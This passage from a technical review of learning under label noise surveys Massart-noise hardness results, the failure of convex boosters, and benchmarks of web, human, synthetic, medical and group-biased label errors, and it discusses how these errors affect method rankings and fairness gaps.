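| (1, 0) | 20% | 0.012 | −0.148 |

Cleaning the larger group cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 4%, but the worse plane now has the lower loss. Each clean item on the correct side reduces the loss by an amount that grows with its distance from the plane, so moving the plane away from the large group lowers the loss even if the plane then misclassifies the small one. No plane that classifies both groups correctly has a loss below −0.113. Changing the loss function doesn't solve the problem in general, because for every decreasing convex loss, the 2019 paper constructs data with Massart noise on which the minimising plane can misclassify half of the items.

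With unlimited computing time, fewer flips would only help, because the labels would carry more information about the true plane. The difficulty is computational. Kearns's correction subtracts a single flip rate, and a learner can't subtract unknown rates that differ from item to item.

The lowest possible error on the noisy labels is the average flip rate, which theorists call OPT. In the example where the larger group has clean labels, OPT is 4%, but the 2019 algorithm guarantees only about 20%. Diakonikolas and Kane (*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, 2020) proved that efficient statistical-query algorithms cannot in general do better than a constant multiple of η. Nasser and Tiegel (*Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, 2022) raised this limit to η. Their result holds even if every flip probability is either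 0 or η and nearly all the labels are clean.

These proofs use data with a hidden direction. The data follow a bell curve in every other direction, and along the hidden one the positive and negative examples each match the bell curve in many of their simple averages. A learner that doesn't know the direction can therefore detect almost no link between features and labels. This construction is impossible under random flips at a uniform rate below one half, because Kearns's method would find the plane.

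Statistical queries cover most, but not all, known learning techniques. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) extended the constant-multiple limit to every polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof assumes that Learning with Errors is hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can tell linear equations with small random errors apart from random numbers. Cryptographers widely believe this assumption.

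More recent work has made learning up to this limit more efficient. In *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) studied data with no points within distance γ of the true plane. Their algorithm reaches an error rate of η + ε with about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the best known efficient methods for random flips. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) cites strong evidence that polynomial-time algorithms can't do better than η + ε.

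However, the same guarantee is weaker under Massart noise than under random flips. Under random flips, the true rule also has an error of η on noisy labels, so a rule that reaches η + ε is almost correct when ε is small. Under Massart noise, a rule with that error can differ from the true one on as many as 2η + ε of the items. If η is 20%, a benchmark that scores predictions against clean labels could therefore show almost no errors under random flips and about 40% under Massart noise.

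### When an adversary chooses the labels

In the agnostic model, an adversary can flip any labels up to a fixed fraction of the total, and can put all the flips in one group of items with no limit on the flip rate there. Amit Daniely proved in 2016 that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error rate noticeably below 50% in this model, even when the best plane's error shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. Daniely also ruled out other efficient algorithms, assuming that certain random logic problems are hard to solve.

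The table compares the guarantees for numbers like those in the example. All errors are measured on noisy labels.

| Assumption | Wrong labels | Lowest possible error | Best efficient guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at 20% | 20% | 20% | about 20% |
| Massart noise with a 20% ceiling | 4% | 4% | about 20% |
| Adversarial flips | 4% | 4% | about 50% |

Learning is much easier when the items follow a bell curve in every direction. Efficient algorithms can then keep the error within a constant multiple of OPT, even if an adversary picks the labels. However, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) rules out polynomial-time algorithms that get slightly closer to OPT than 1/√(log d), again assuming that Learning with Errors is hard.

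### Random flips that defeat boosting

Efficient learning under random flips is possible, but some popular methods fail at it. Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost combine many weak rules into a weighted vote, v·x. Many of them choose the weights v by minimising the average of φ(y(v·x)), where y is the given label, +1 or −1. The function φ is a convex potential, which means it is smooth and convex and falls towards zero as the vote becomes more confidently correct. AdaBoost uses φ(z) = e^(−z).

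Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* that for every convex potential and every flip rate between zero and one half, there is a simple data set that a booster minimizing that potential learns well from clean labels. When labels are randomly flipped at that rate, the booster's error on the true labels is 50%. Stopping training early or limiting the total weight doesn't prevent this.

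A four-item example shows how label noise can make AdaBoost fail. All four items are truly positive, with one at (1, 0), two at (0.05, −0.05) and one at (0.05, 0.25). The weights v = (1, 0) classify all of them correctly, and on clean labels AdaBoost's loss keeps falling as the first weight increases. If 20% of the labels flip, a large first weight raises the loss, because the penalty on mislabelled copies of the item at (1, 0) grows exponentially with that weight. The loss is now lowest at about v = (0.79, 1.38). The second weight raises the score of the item at (0.05, 0.25) but makes the scores of the two items at (0.05, −0.05) negative, so both are misclassified.

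This result rules out only one family of methods, so it doesn't contradict Kearns's theorem. Long and Servedio point out that boosters based on branching programs are outside this family and do tolerate random flips. The 2019 halfspace algorithm also uses a convex loss, but that loss keeps decreasing past zero as a correct prediction becomes more confident, whereas a convex potential levels off.

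Later authors often stated the result too broadly. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including a statement that convex boosters are "necessarily sensitive to noise". In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), Mansour, Nock and Williamson argue that the failure comes from restricting the learner to linear rules, not from the loss or the algorithm.

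Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2015, the "unhinged" loss 1 − z. If the size of the weights is limited, minimising this loss gives the same classifier with or without random flips. But Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, constructed separable data on which the classifier is wrong half the time even with clean labels. This method would look perfectly robust on a benchmark that measured only the drop in accuracy caused by noise.

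### Helpful changes that break algorithms

Massart noise is one of many semi-random models, in which an adversary makes a restricted set of changes to randomly generated data. In some of these models, the adversary can only make changes that seem to help, yet these changes can break algorithms that work on purely random data.

Suppose a network of 1,000 people contains a hidden clique of 200 who are all linked to each other, and every other pair is linked with probability one half. Clique members have about 599 links each and everyone else has about 500, so counting links identifies the clique. An adversary then deletes about 133 of each member's links to outsiders. This leaves the clique intact and creates no new one, but everyone now has about 466 links, so counting links no longer identifies the clique.

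*Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (2022) notes that basic statistics and spectral methods fail under such deletions. Spectral methods look for the main patterns of variation in the table of links. Algorithms based on semidefinite programming, which needs more computation, still find hidden cliques of size order √n in a network of n people.

Algorithms that divide a network into communities can fail in similar ways when the adversary adds links within communities or removes links between them. *A semidefinite program for unbalanced multisection in the stochastic block model* (2015) describes how making part of one community denser can lead a spectral method to split it. *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) treats this as a kind of overfitting, in which the algorithm depends on regularities of a purely random network,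 such as how many links each member has. Some of the difficulty is more fundamental, since partly recovering two hidden groups is provably harder in the semi-random version than in the random one, according to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020).

An algorithm that relies less on the random model can avoid the problem. *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction* (2014) gives algorithms whose error bounds stay the same when an adversary chooses the values of the corrupted items, because the proofs use few details of how the random data are generated. Testing on purely random data can't distinguish such an algorithm from a fragile one, but testing on data with a few seemingly helpful changes might.

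### Constructed data and typical data

The hardness theorems show that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every data set, and their proofs use very unusual data sets. In the proofs for Massart noise, the features are products of a smaller set of variables, and the labels depend on a hidden direction in the space of those variables. Few people would expect hospital records or photographs to have this structure.

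Efficient algorithms can get within ε of OPT under Massart noise when the items are spread evenly over a sphere. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) reviews earlier work on this case. Anyone using such an algorithm has to know that the items are spread this way. In a newer line of research, which includes *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), the algorithm first tests the data and guarantees its answer only if they pass.

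The theorems are also little help in predicting how practical methods would rank on a particular data set. A guarantee of η + ε limits how badly a method can do, but a method without a guarantee may still do better. The unhinged loss fails on the constructed data, but Long and Servedio cite experiments in which it was reasonably accurate on natural data. Hardness results describe how computing time grows as problems get larger, so they don't show how long a given problem with 50 features would take.

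## Wrong labels in image and text datasets: random flips, web labels and human mistakes

In 2017, researchers still disagreed about how much random label noise a deep neural network can tolerate when learning from images. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of training labels with random ones and found that accuracy on new images fell sharply. The same year, David Rolnick and colleagues reported that networks could learn even when wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones. On the MNIST digits, accuracy stayed above 90% with 100 random labels for every correct one.

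The two groups used different rules. Zhang's group replaced correct labels, while Rolnick's group kept them all and added copies of each image with random labels. If an image gets 100 random labels spread over ten classes, each class receives about ten, so the image ends up with about 11 correct labels and ten of each wrong one. About 89% of the labels are wrong, but the correct one is still the most common. Replacing labels until 89% are wrong would leave only about 6,600 of MNIST's 60,000 training images with a correct label. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) cited this contradiction in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* as a reason to study real errors, since a tiny change in an artificial rule could reverse a finding.

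### Web labels at ten controlled rates

To control the rate of real web errors, Jiang and colleagues started from two clean datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). They searched Google Images for each class and asked three to five workers whether each image matched its label. From about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images, they identified 54,400 wrongly labelled images for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars.

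They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the training images in each class with web images that did not belong to that class, leaving the labels unchanged, and called this "red" noise. For comparison, they made "blue" versions with symmetric label noise at the same ten rates.

Random flips and web labels produce different kinds of error. A random flip can label a ladybug as a hotdog, while a web search for ladybugs returns flies and other bugs, many of which belong to none of the 100 classes. Web errors also depend on the individual picture. For example, a Honda Civic looks much like a Honda Accord from the side, but people rarely confuse the two from the front.

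The table gives accuracy on clean images, averaged over the ten noise rates. MentorMix, the researchers' own robust method, combines MentorNet, which favours examples whose labels the network already predicts well, with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Dataset and starting point | Plain training, random flips | Plain training, web errors | MentorMix, random flips | MentorMix, web errors |
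|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pre-trained network | 82.3% | 81.6% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% | 67.7% | 83.6% |
| Stanford Cars, pre-trained network | 70.0% | 82.4% | 78.2% | 86.9% |

Plain training gave higher accuracy with web errors than with random flips in three of the four settings. The gap was widest at high error rates. With 80% of labels wrong, a training set for Stanford Cars has only about eight correctly labelled pictures of each car model. A pre-trained network reached 60.0% accuracy with web errors, against 16.1% with random flips. The exception, Mini-ImageNet with a pre-trained network, is an easy case because the network had already learned these classes from correctly labelled ImageNet pictures.

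Web photographs might differ from the original ones in ways unrelated to labels, so the researchers also built training sets entirely from web images. Accuracy still varied much less across the ten rates than with random flips. For models trained from scratch on Stanford Cars, the standard deviation was 12.7 percentage points with web errors and 34.7 with flips.

Web errors did less damage than random flips, but robust training also repaired less of that damage. When networks were trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, MentorMix beat plain training by 12.6 points with random flips but by only 2.1 with web errors. A benchmark with random flips would therefore have overstated both the harm from web errors and the benefit of MentorMix.

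Some rankings changed too. On Stanford Cars with a pre-trained network, MentorNet beat Mixup under random flips (75.9% to 73.1%) but lost under web errors (82.6% to 85.0%). The scores for every method are somewhat inflated because the researchers used clean images to pick the best settings and the best moment in training, which someone with only noisy labels could not do.

Among seven pre-trained networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to do better after further training on noisy labels, under both kinds of noise. For web errors, the correlation was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars.

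### How networks memorise wrong labels

A large network that trains for long enough can fit almost any labels, even random ones. In 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that such a network tends to learn patterns shared by many images first and to memorise individual wrong labels later. Accuracy on new images therefore rises to a peak and then falls. Many robust methods rely on this order: some stop training early, and others flag an example as possibly mislabelled if its loss (a measure of how badly the network predicts its label) stays high.

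Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell much less after its peak with web errors than with flipped labels. When a pre-trained network learned from Stanford Cars with 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy peaked at 69.3% and ended at 56.8%. With 40% web errors, it peaked at 82.2% and ended at 81.4%. Stopping at the peak would have gained 12.5 points with flipped labels and 0.8 points with web errors.

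The researchers suggest that networks may not learn patterns first under web noise, but accuracy on test images can't distinguish this from another explanation. A network may memorise a fly labelled "ladybug" as late as it would a flipped label, but with little effect on its score because the test set contains no flies.

### Three paid annotators for each image

Wei and colleagues collected mistakes from people who labelled images directly. They paid 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Three workers labelled each image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label about 9%.

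A third version of the labels, called "worst", has 40% errors. For each image, it uses a wrong label if any of the three workers gave one. Choosing labels this way requires knowing the true ones, so the error rate is artificial even though the mistakes are real.

The workers tended to mislabel the same images. About 40% of the images had at least one wrong label, compared with the roughly 44% expected if the three workers had erred independently. For about 240 images, all three gave the same wrong answer. The researchers had split the images at random into ten batches, but in one set of labels, with one label per image, the error rate ranged from 13% in one batch to 28% in another. They suspect that more workers on the worst batch submitted careless or malicious answers.

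Wei and colleagues tested whether the mistakes depended on the image as well as its class. They used a network trained on clean labels to sort the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures, then counted how often the workers gave each wrong label in each cluster. They compared these counts with those from synthetic labels that had the same overall rates of confusion between classes, but with errors placed at random within each class.

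The human error rates differed from the synthetic ones far more than two clusterings of the synthetic labels differed from each other (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). This p-value exaggerates the evidence because the test counts ten repeats on the same human labels as separate observations. But the difference was significant for every class except automobiles.

The researchers also collected one label per image for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 40% of those labels were wrong. Only about half the classes showed significant dependence on the image, but the test could have missed weaker effects because each cluster held about 100 images, compared with 1,000 in CIFAR-10. Some of the "wrong" labels were reasonable. For example, workers often chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish when the official label was "flatfish".

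### The same confusions placed at random

The synthetic labels also let Wei and colleagues compare learning methods while keeping the confusions between classes the same. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on the 40% set.

| Method | Synthetic errors | Human errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.7% | 77.7% | −9.0 |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% | −7.1 |
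| Co-teaching | 85.7% | 83.8% | −1.9 |
| ELR | 81.9% | 83.6% | +1.6 |
| Divide-Mix | 93.6% | 92.6% | −1.0 |

Forward correction adjusts the training loss using an estimated table of confusions. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other. ELR, or early-learning regularisation, discourages a network from abandoning what it learned early in training. Divide-Mix sorts examples into probably clean and probably mislabelled groups by their loss, and treats the second group as unlabelled. (The paper's summary of the gaps gives 0.29 points for Divide-Mix on this set, but the row has slipped by one column, and the full results give 0.99.)

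ELR scored almost five points below plain training under synthetic errors but almost six points above it under human ones. Ten robust methods, including ELR, scored below plain training on the synthetic labels, two of them by only 0.02 points, but beat it by 2.8 to 7.7 points on the human labels. Someone who relied on the synthetic test would have concluded that these methods were not worth using.

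This reversal also appears with the majority labels, of which only 9% are wrong, so the artificial 40% rate doesn't explain it. Plain training scored 92.1% and ELR 91.6% under synthetic errors, but under human errors plain training fell to 87.8% while ELR scored 92.4%. However, Divide-Mix came first on the 40% set under both kinds of error, among the methods tested on both.

Memorisation is a likely reason for the larger damage to plain training. Wei and colleagues counted an image as memorised when the network gave one class a probability above 95%. Networks memorised images more easily with human labels than with synthetic ones, including images whose labels were wrong. The researchers attribute this to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images. If many similar trucks are labelled "automobile", the network can learn the mistake as a pattern.

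### Replaced pictures and relabelled pictures

Jiang and colleagues found that web errors did less harm than synthetic noise, while Wei and colleagues found that annotators' errors did more. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies used different synthetic baselines. Jiang and colleagues used symmetric flips, which can give a picture any label. In Wei and colleagues' synthetic labels, a wrong label usually names a similar class, as it does in their human labels.

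A wrong label that is close to the right one may still help a network learn useful features. This would give web errors an advantage over symmetric flips, but not human errors over their synthetic counterpart. The number of classes may also matter. On CIFAR-100, plain training did only 1.2 points worse with human errors than with synthetic ones, and several robust methods did slightly better with human errors.

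The studies also differ in the kind of picture that gets a wrong label. When an annotator labels a truck "automobile", the mistake conflicts with correct labels for similar images, because the test set contains many such trucks. When a web error labels a fly "ladybug", there is no such conflict, because the test set contains no flies. This difference is smaller for Stanford Cars, where a mislabeled picture may show another of the 196 models. Neither study varied the baseline and the kind of picture separately, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

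*NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is a text benchmark built from how-to articles on the website wikiHow. Language models are given a step from an article and have to pick the article's category out of 158. For instance, "Check calories on food packaging" belongs to "Losing Weight". To create a wrong label, Wu, Ding and colleagues kept the category and replaced the step with a similar one from another category, which may be outside the 158. They measured similarity using numerical representations of the verbs, and replaced the steps with the closest matches in other categories first.

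If replacing items does limited harm, accuracy should fall slowly as the error rate rises. BART, the most accurate model on clean data, scored 61.7% without errors, 54.6% with 40% errors and 49.8% with 60% errors, or about 81% of its original accuracy. The pre-trained network on Stanford Cars kept 80% of its accuracy with 60% web errors, but only 52% with 60% random flips.

The similarity fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. How much accuracy a model keeps depends heavily on the task and on its pre-training. On Mini-ImageNet, the pre-trained network kept about 95% of its peak accuracy even with 60% of the labels randomly flipped.

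The errors in this benchmark are also less natural than the description "real-world" noise suggests. Wu and colleagues based their rules on psychological research and assigned each category to one of three causes of error: similar sub-categories, missing expert knowledge, or lapses of attention on rare categories. But no annotator made these mistakes, and the designers gave all three causes the same error rate. With 10% errors, two of the seven models scored slightly higher than on clean data. This may be chance, or removing steps that were easy to confuse with other categories may have helped.

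### Generating errors that depend on the image

Researchers have also tried to generate instance-dependent label noise without human annotators. One common method compares an image's features with randomly chosen directions to decide which wrong label the image gets. The errors depend on the image, but the random directions are unrelated to what people find confusing. Another method, by Gu and colleagues, trains imperfect classifiers and uses them as annotators.

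*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces wrong labels by damaging the pictures. Each picture gets one of 15 effects, such as blur, fog or reduced contrast, and four classifiers then label the result. A dog in a very low-contrast picture may look like a black cat. The benchmark uses one of the four answers, chosen at random, as the training label. On CIFAR-10, the 15 effects at three severities give 45 versions of the dataset, with 8% to 75% of labels wrong.

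They measure dependence on the image with

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p̄ᵢ‖²,

where pᵢ contains the probabilities of each label for image i, and p̄ᵢ is their average over all images of the same class. The result is zero if every image in a class has the same error probabilities. At noise rates near 48%, two of their versions scored 0.140 and 0.171, against 0.152 for the benchmark by Gu and colleagues. The two approaches therefore produce similar amounts of dependence, though not necessarily the same mistakes.

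Islam and colleagues also compared their labels with CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They measured the difference with total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one set of label probabilities into the other. Their labels were closest to the human ones under mild weather effects and mild digital effects, such as small changes in contrast. At about 10% noise, the distance was 0.13 for light frost and 0.18 for the older benchmark. Near 48% noise, the distances were about 0.5 and 0.74.

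These numbers are weaker evidence of realism than they seem, because the distance mostly measures the amount of noise. People choose the official label about 95% of the time in CIFAR-10H, so any set with 48% errors is far from CIFAR-10H, whatever the pattern of those errors.

The distances are also probably not comparable with those from the older benchmark. Under the usual definition, the average distance can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, which is about 0.53 for 48% noise. The reported 0.74 is well above this limit, and the older benchmark's figures at lower noise rates exceed their limits too.

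How much people disagree on labels depends on how researchers collect them. For CIFAR-10H, workers had no time limit, and the researchers removed those who did badly on easy images. Wei and colleagues set a time limit, paid bonuses for volume and did not screen workers for accuracy. Single labels were wrong about 5% of the time in CIFAR-10H and 18% in Wei and colleagues' dataset, so a noise generator has no single human error rate to match.

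### Damaged pictures and the ranking of methods

Methods ranked the same on the new benchmark as on the older one at low and medium noise rates. At about 10% noise, Co-teaching beat plain training by 85.6% to 84.4% on the older benchmark and by 86.8% to 85.0% on the new one with light frost. Near 48% noise, Co-teaching still led on the older benchmark, by 65.8% to 63.3%, but on the new one with errors from Gaussian noise, it fell to 44.9% while plain training reached 60.6%.

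In the Gaussian version, the classifiers had labelled many animals and vehicles "frog". The share of images with that label rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images labelled "frog" showed frogs. Such consistent errors are easy to learn, so the loss on them can be as low as on correct examples. Co-teaching then keeps mislabelled images and discards correct ones. It failed in the same way when the researchers began only with images that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before the damage.

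This reversal doesn't show how methods would rank on human labels. On the 40% set from Wei and colleagues, Co-teaching beat plain training by about six points, the same order as on the older benchmark. The noise rates and training procedures differ, and heavy damage to the picture also produces mistakes that a person who saw the original would be unlikely to make. These versions are more useful for finding when a method fails than for predicting how well it handles human mistakes.

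The scores for DivideMix warrant more caution. The method reached only 69% to 72% at about 10% noise, far below plain training, whereas Wei and colleagues measured 95% with 9% human errors. The gap may come from the training setup rather than the noise.

The same experiments test whether wrong labels do less harm when the pictures are damaged too. Islam and colleagues trained networks on the original pictures and the damaged ones, with the same wrong labels each time, and tested both on clean images. With glass blur and 65% noise, plain training scored 41.2% on the original pictures and 47.8% on the blurred ones. With heavy pixelation, the scores were 46.5% and 49.5%.

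Training on damaged pictures would normally lower accuracy on clean ones, so these gains support the idea that a wrong label does less harm when its picture no longer resembles the test images. But strong loss of contrast lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 51.4%, and at low noise rates the choice of pictures made little difference.

### Medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares plain training with ten robust methods on seven medical datasets, four with synthetic label errors and three with errors that arose in practice. Those three are DRTiD and Kaggle DR+, which contain photographs of the retina, and CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays. In DRTiD, community health workers graded eye disease, and an expert consensus provided the correct grades. In CheXpert, software extracted the labels from radiologists'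 reports.

The best methods differed by kind of noise. DivideMix and Co-teaching+ (a variant of Co-teaching) did best under symmetric noise, while Co-teaching and a related method, CoDis, did best under instance-dependent noise. On the real errors, SCE and CDR did best. SCE adds a second, more noise-tolerant term to the loss, and CDR reduces updates to the parts of a network most likely to memorise errors. The table shows average accuracy over the last few rounds of training. PathMNIST is a set of tissue images with nine classes of roughly equal size.

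| Method | PathMNIST, 50% instance-dependent errors | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 56.5% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-teaching | 86.5% | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix | 82.4% | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| SCE | 56.2% | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| CDR | 59.1% | 50.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |

Co-teaching beat plain training by 30 points on PathMNIST but lost to it on all three datasets with real errors. Those datasets also differ from PathMNIST in their images, tasks and class sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise pattern.

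Class size alone can reverse the ranking. Most of the skin lesion pictures in DermaMNIST belong to one class. With 20% synthetic errors in this dataset, Co-teaching reached 73.1% and plain training 80.0%. Correctly labelled examples of rare classes often had a high loss, so Co-teaching treated them as mislabelled. It discarded every correct example of two rare classes early in training and scored zero on both. Filtering by loss could harm a small demographic group in the same way.

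Ma and colleagues checked this by making PathMNIST unbalanced, with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. With 20% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching still beat plain training overall, by 87.6% to 82.5%, but did worse on the rare classes. Imbalance can therefore explain some of Co-teaching's failure on medical data, but not necessarily all.

The researchers then modified DISC, another method that selects examples, by giving each class its own threshold for accepting a label. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, and the modified version came first on all three datasets with real errors. They also changed the loss and the early phase of training, so the thresholds may account for only part of the gain.

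Their synthetic errors were also only partly instance-dependent. A classifier chose each wrong label based on the image, but each image's chance of being mislabelled was a random number near the target rate. Difficult images were therefore no more likely to be mislabelled than easy ones, whereas human annotators mislabelled difficult CIFAR-10 images more often.

The ranking also depended on when each method was scored. On DRTiD, plain training fell from a peak of 61.5% to 46.4% by the end of training. When the researchers stopped each method at its best score on a validation set with noisy labels, which a hospital could also do, plain training reached 59.4% and beat all ten original robust methods. SCE, the best of them, reached 55.1%.

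## Errors and gaps concentrated in one group of a table

Tables of patients, loan applicants or survey respondents usually record who each row describes, so a benchmark designer can concentrate errors in one group's rows. Jackson and colleagues did this with 15 tables, the smallest holding 2,220 credit applications and the largest about 4 million census survey records. They trained 22 kinds of classifier on the damaged tables.

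Their benchmark, Fault Lines, has six rules for flipping yes-or-no labels, and the main experiments compare two conditions. One is random flips at rates of up to 50%. The other, which they call biased noise, combines two of the rules, so that a flip depends on both a person's group and their true label:

P(flip) = p₀ if the person is in the group and the true label is 0,
P(flip) = p₁ if the person is in the group and the true label is 1,
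P(flip) = 0 for everyone else.

Their example is a diabetes table in which the group is people with a high body mass index. Clinicians may assume that a heavy patient has diabetes, so "no diabetes" often becomes "diabetes". They rarely reverse a confirmed diagnosis, so p₀ is larger than p₁.

The main tests flip 30% of the labels in the chosen group. Each group makes up 19% to 33% of its table, so Jackson and colleagues estimate that about 7% of all labels are wrong, with a range of 6% to 10%. These figures may be too high for some tables, because the 30% may apply only to the class being flipped. In the table on hospital deaths, 30% of the group is 9% of all patients, but only about 8% of patients died, so that many labels can't all flip from "died" to "survived".

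### Forty percent at random, seven percent in one group

Jackson and colleagues measured accuracy and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The table shows averages for random flips.

| Classifier | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 30–40% flipped | AUC, no flips | AUC, 30–40% flipped |
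|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT | 85.4% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 79.0% |
| CatBoost | 85.1% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 78.8% |
| FT Transformer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| ResNet | 83.8% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 76.9% |
| SVM | 83.4% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 71.8% |

CatBoost and Robust-GBDT are boosting methods that use small decision trees as their weak rules. Robust-GBDT also has a loss designed for noisy labels. FT Transformer and ResNet are neural networks, and the SVM separates the classes with a plane.

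Biased noise in about 7% of the labels lowered ResNet's AUC by 4.4% on average. This was roughly as harmful as random flips in 30–40% of the labels, which lowered it by about 4 points. Random flips in 10–20% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 points. The best classifiers lost only one or two points of accuracy to heavy random noise, but comparing that loss with ResNet's drop in AUC under biased noise exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of noise.

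The fairest comparison of biased and random label errors holds the overall error rate fixed. Jackson and colleagues did this with CatBoost on the hypertension table, where the biased flips relabelled some people in poverty as not having hypertension. Accuracy fell much more under biased flips than under the same number of random ones.

### How one-sided flips move the cut-off

People with identical records can have different outcomes, so a classifier in effect estimates the probability p that someone is positive. If every label flips at the same rate, below one half, the arithmetic is the same as in Angluin and Laird's model. The chance that the recorded label is positive still rises with p, and it is 50% exactly when p is 50%. A classifier trained on enough of these labels would therefore rank people in the same order and make the same yes-or-no predictions as one trained on the correct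 labels. When data are limited, the flips make its estimates noisier, which is one reason AUC still falls.

Now suppose that 30% of the negative labels in one group become positive and nothing else changes. For members of that group, the chance of a positive label is

0.3 + 0.7p,

which reaches 50% when p is only 29%. The classifier will call a group member positive at a true risk of 29% and everyone else at 50%. The ranking changes too, because a group member with a 5% risk now looks like a 33.5% risk and moves ahead of an outsider with a 30% risk. More data won't correct this, since the extra labels contain the same distortion.

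The wrong labels outnumbered the right ones in the packed version of the 1,000-record example, but they can do this damage without being a majority. In the halfspace theorems, flip rates below one half left the best rule unchanged, but those theorems assume that the features fully determine the true label.

### A fairness gap behind stable accuracy

The clearest case is a table for predicting unemployment, in which about 3.4% of people are unemployed. The biased rule labels some employed members of one racial group, which makes up 23% of the table, as unemployed. If it mislabels 30% of them, about two thirds of all the "unemployed" labels are false. Randomly flipping 7% of all labels would create about as many false labels but spread them across the whole table.

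Accuracy was near 97% both with and without the biased flips. This is only weak evidence that the flips did little harm, because a classifier that predicted "not unemployed" for every person would score about the same.

Jackson and colleagues therefore also measured fairness in several ways. Predictive parity requires positive predictions to be equally trustworthy in groups a and b:

P(truly positive | predicted positive, group a) = P(truly positive | predicted positive, group b).

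The measure of unfairness is the gap between the two groups. If 60% of the "unemployed" predictions are right in one group and 58% in the other, the gap is 2 percentage points.

According to their abstract, this gap grew by 700% for a plain neural network under 30% biased noise. In their detailed results, however, "up to 700%" is the figure for a different rule, which flips labels only for people who meet conditions on both race and migration status. In either case, the percentage depends on a small starting value. A gap has risen by 700% whether it grows from 2 points to 16 or from 0.1 to 0.8.

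The absolute figures are more informative. Equality of opportunity compares the share of truly positive people whom the classifier finds in each group. Under biased noise in the unemployment table, the gap on this measure reached about 0.79 for logistic regression, out of a maximum of 1. The two transformer models had gaps near zero on clean data and moderate ones afterwards. (A classifier that never predicts unemployment also has a gap of zero, so the clean result may owe something to how rare unemployment is.)

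For ResNet, fairness gaps grew much larger on the tables on income and public coverage, while AUC changed little. On the table on hospital deaths, AUC fell sharply while the fairness measures stayed fairly steady, so neither kind of measure can replace the other.

Random label flips can also widen a fairness gap, even though they ignore group membership. On a table of colleges, flipping 30% of the labels at random nearly doubled one of the SVM's fairness gaps, from 0.065 to 0.124. Groups differ in how common the positive class is, so the same flip rate can damage one group's labels more than another's.

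The group with the most label errors doesn't always have the largest disparity. When Jackson and colleagues flipped labels more often as age increased in a table of hospital readmissions, patients aged 30 to 40 had a larger disparity than older patients, whose labels had more errors. The extra positive labels among older patients distorted the classifier's false-alarm rates for the younger ones.

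### Which classifiers coped

Under biased noise, FT Transformer reached a higher best AUC than XGBoost, the most robust boosting method, on 10 of 13 tables, and its average loss of AUC was a third smaller. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with random noise, where they found boosting more consistently robust.

This is weaker evidence of a ranking reversal than it seems, because FT Transformer already had a better AUC than CatBoost under heavy random flips, although its average leaves out two tables that were too wide for it. Its lead under biased noise also depended on careful tuning. Its accuracy varied across settings with a standard deviation of 6.2%, against 2.0% for XGBoost, and its average performance across settings fell further. Someone with only noisy labels to tune on might not find the good settings.

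Jackson and colleagues hypothesize that the transformer's attention mechanism gives less weight to corrupted features, while boosting builds its trees around them. They did not test this.

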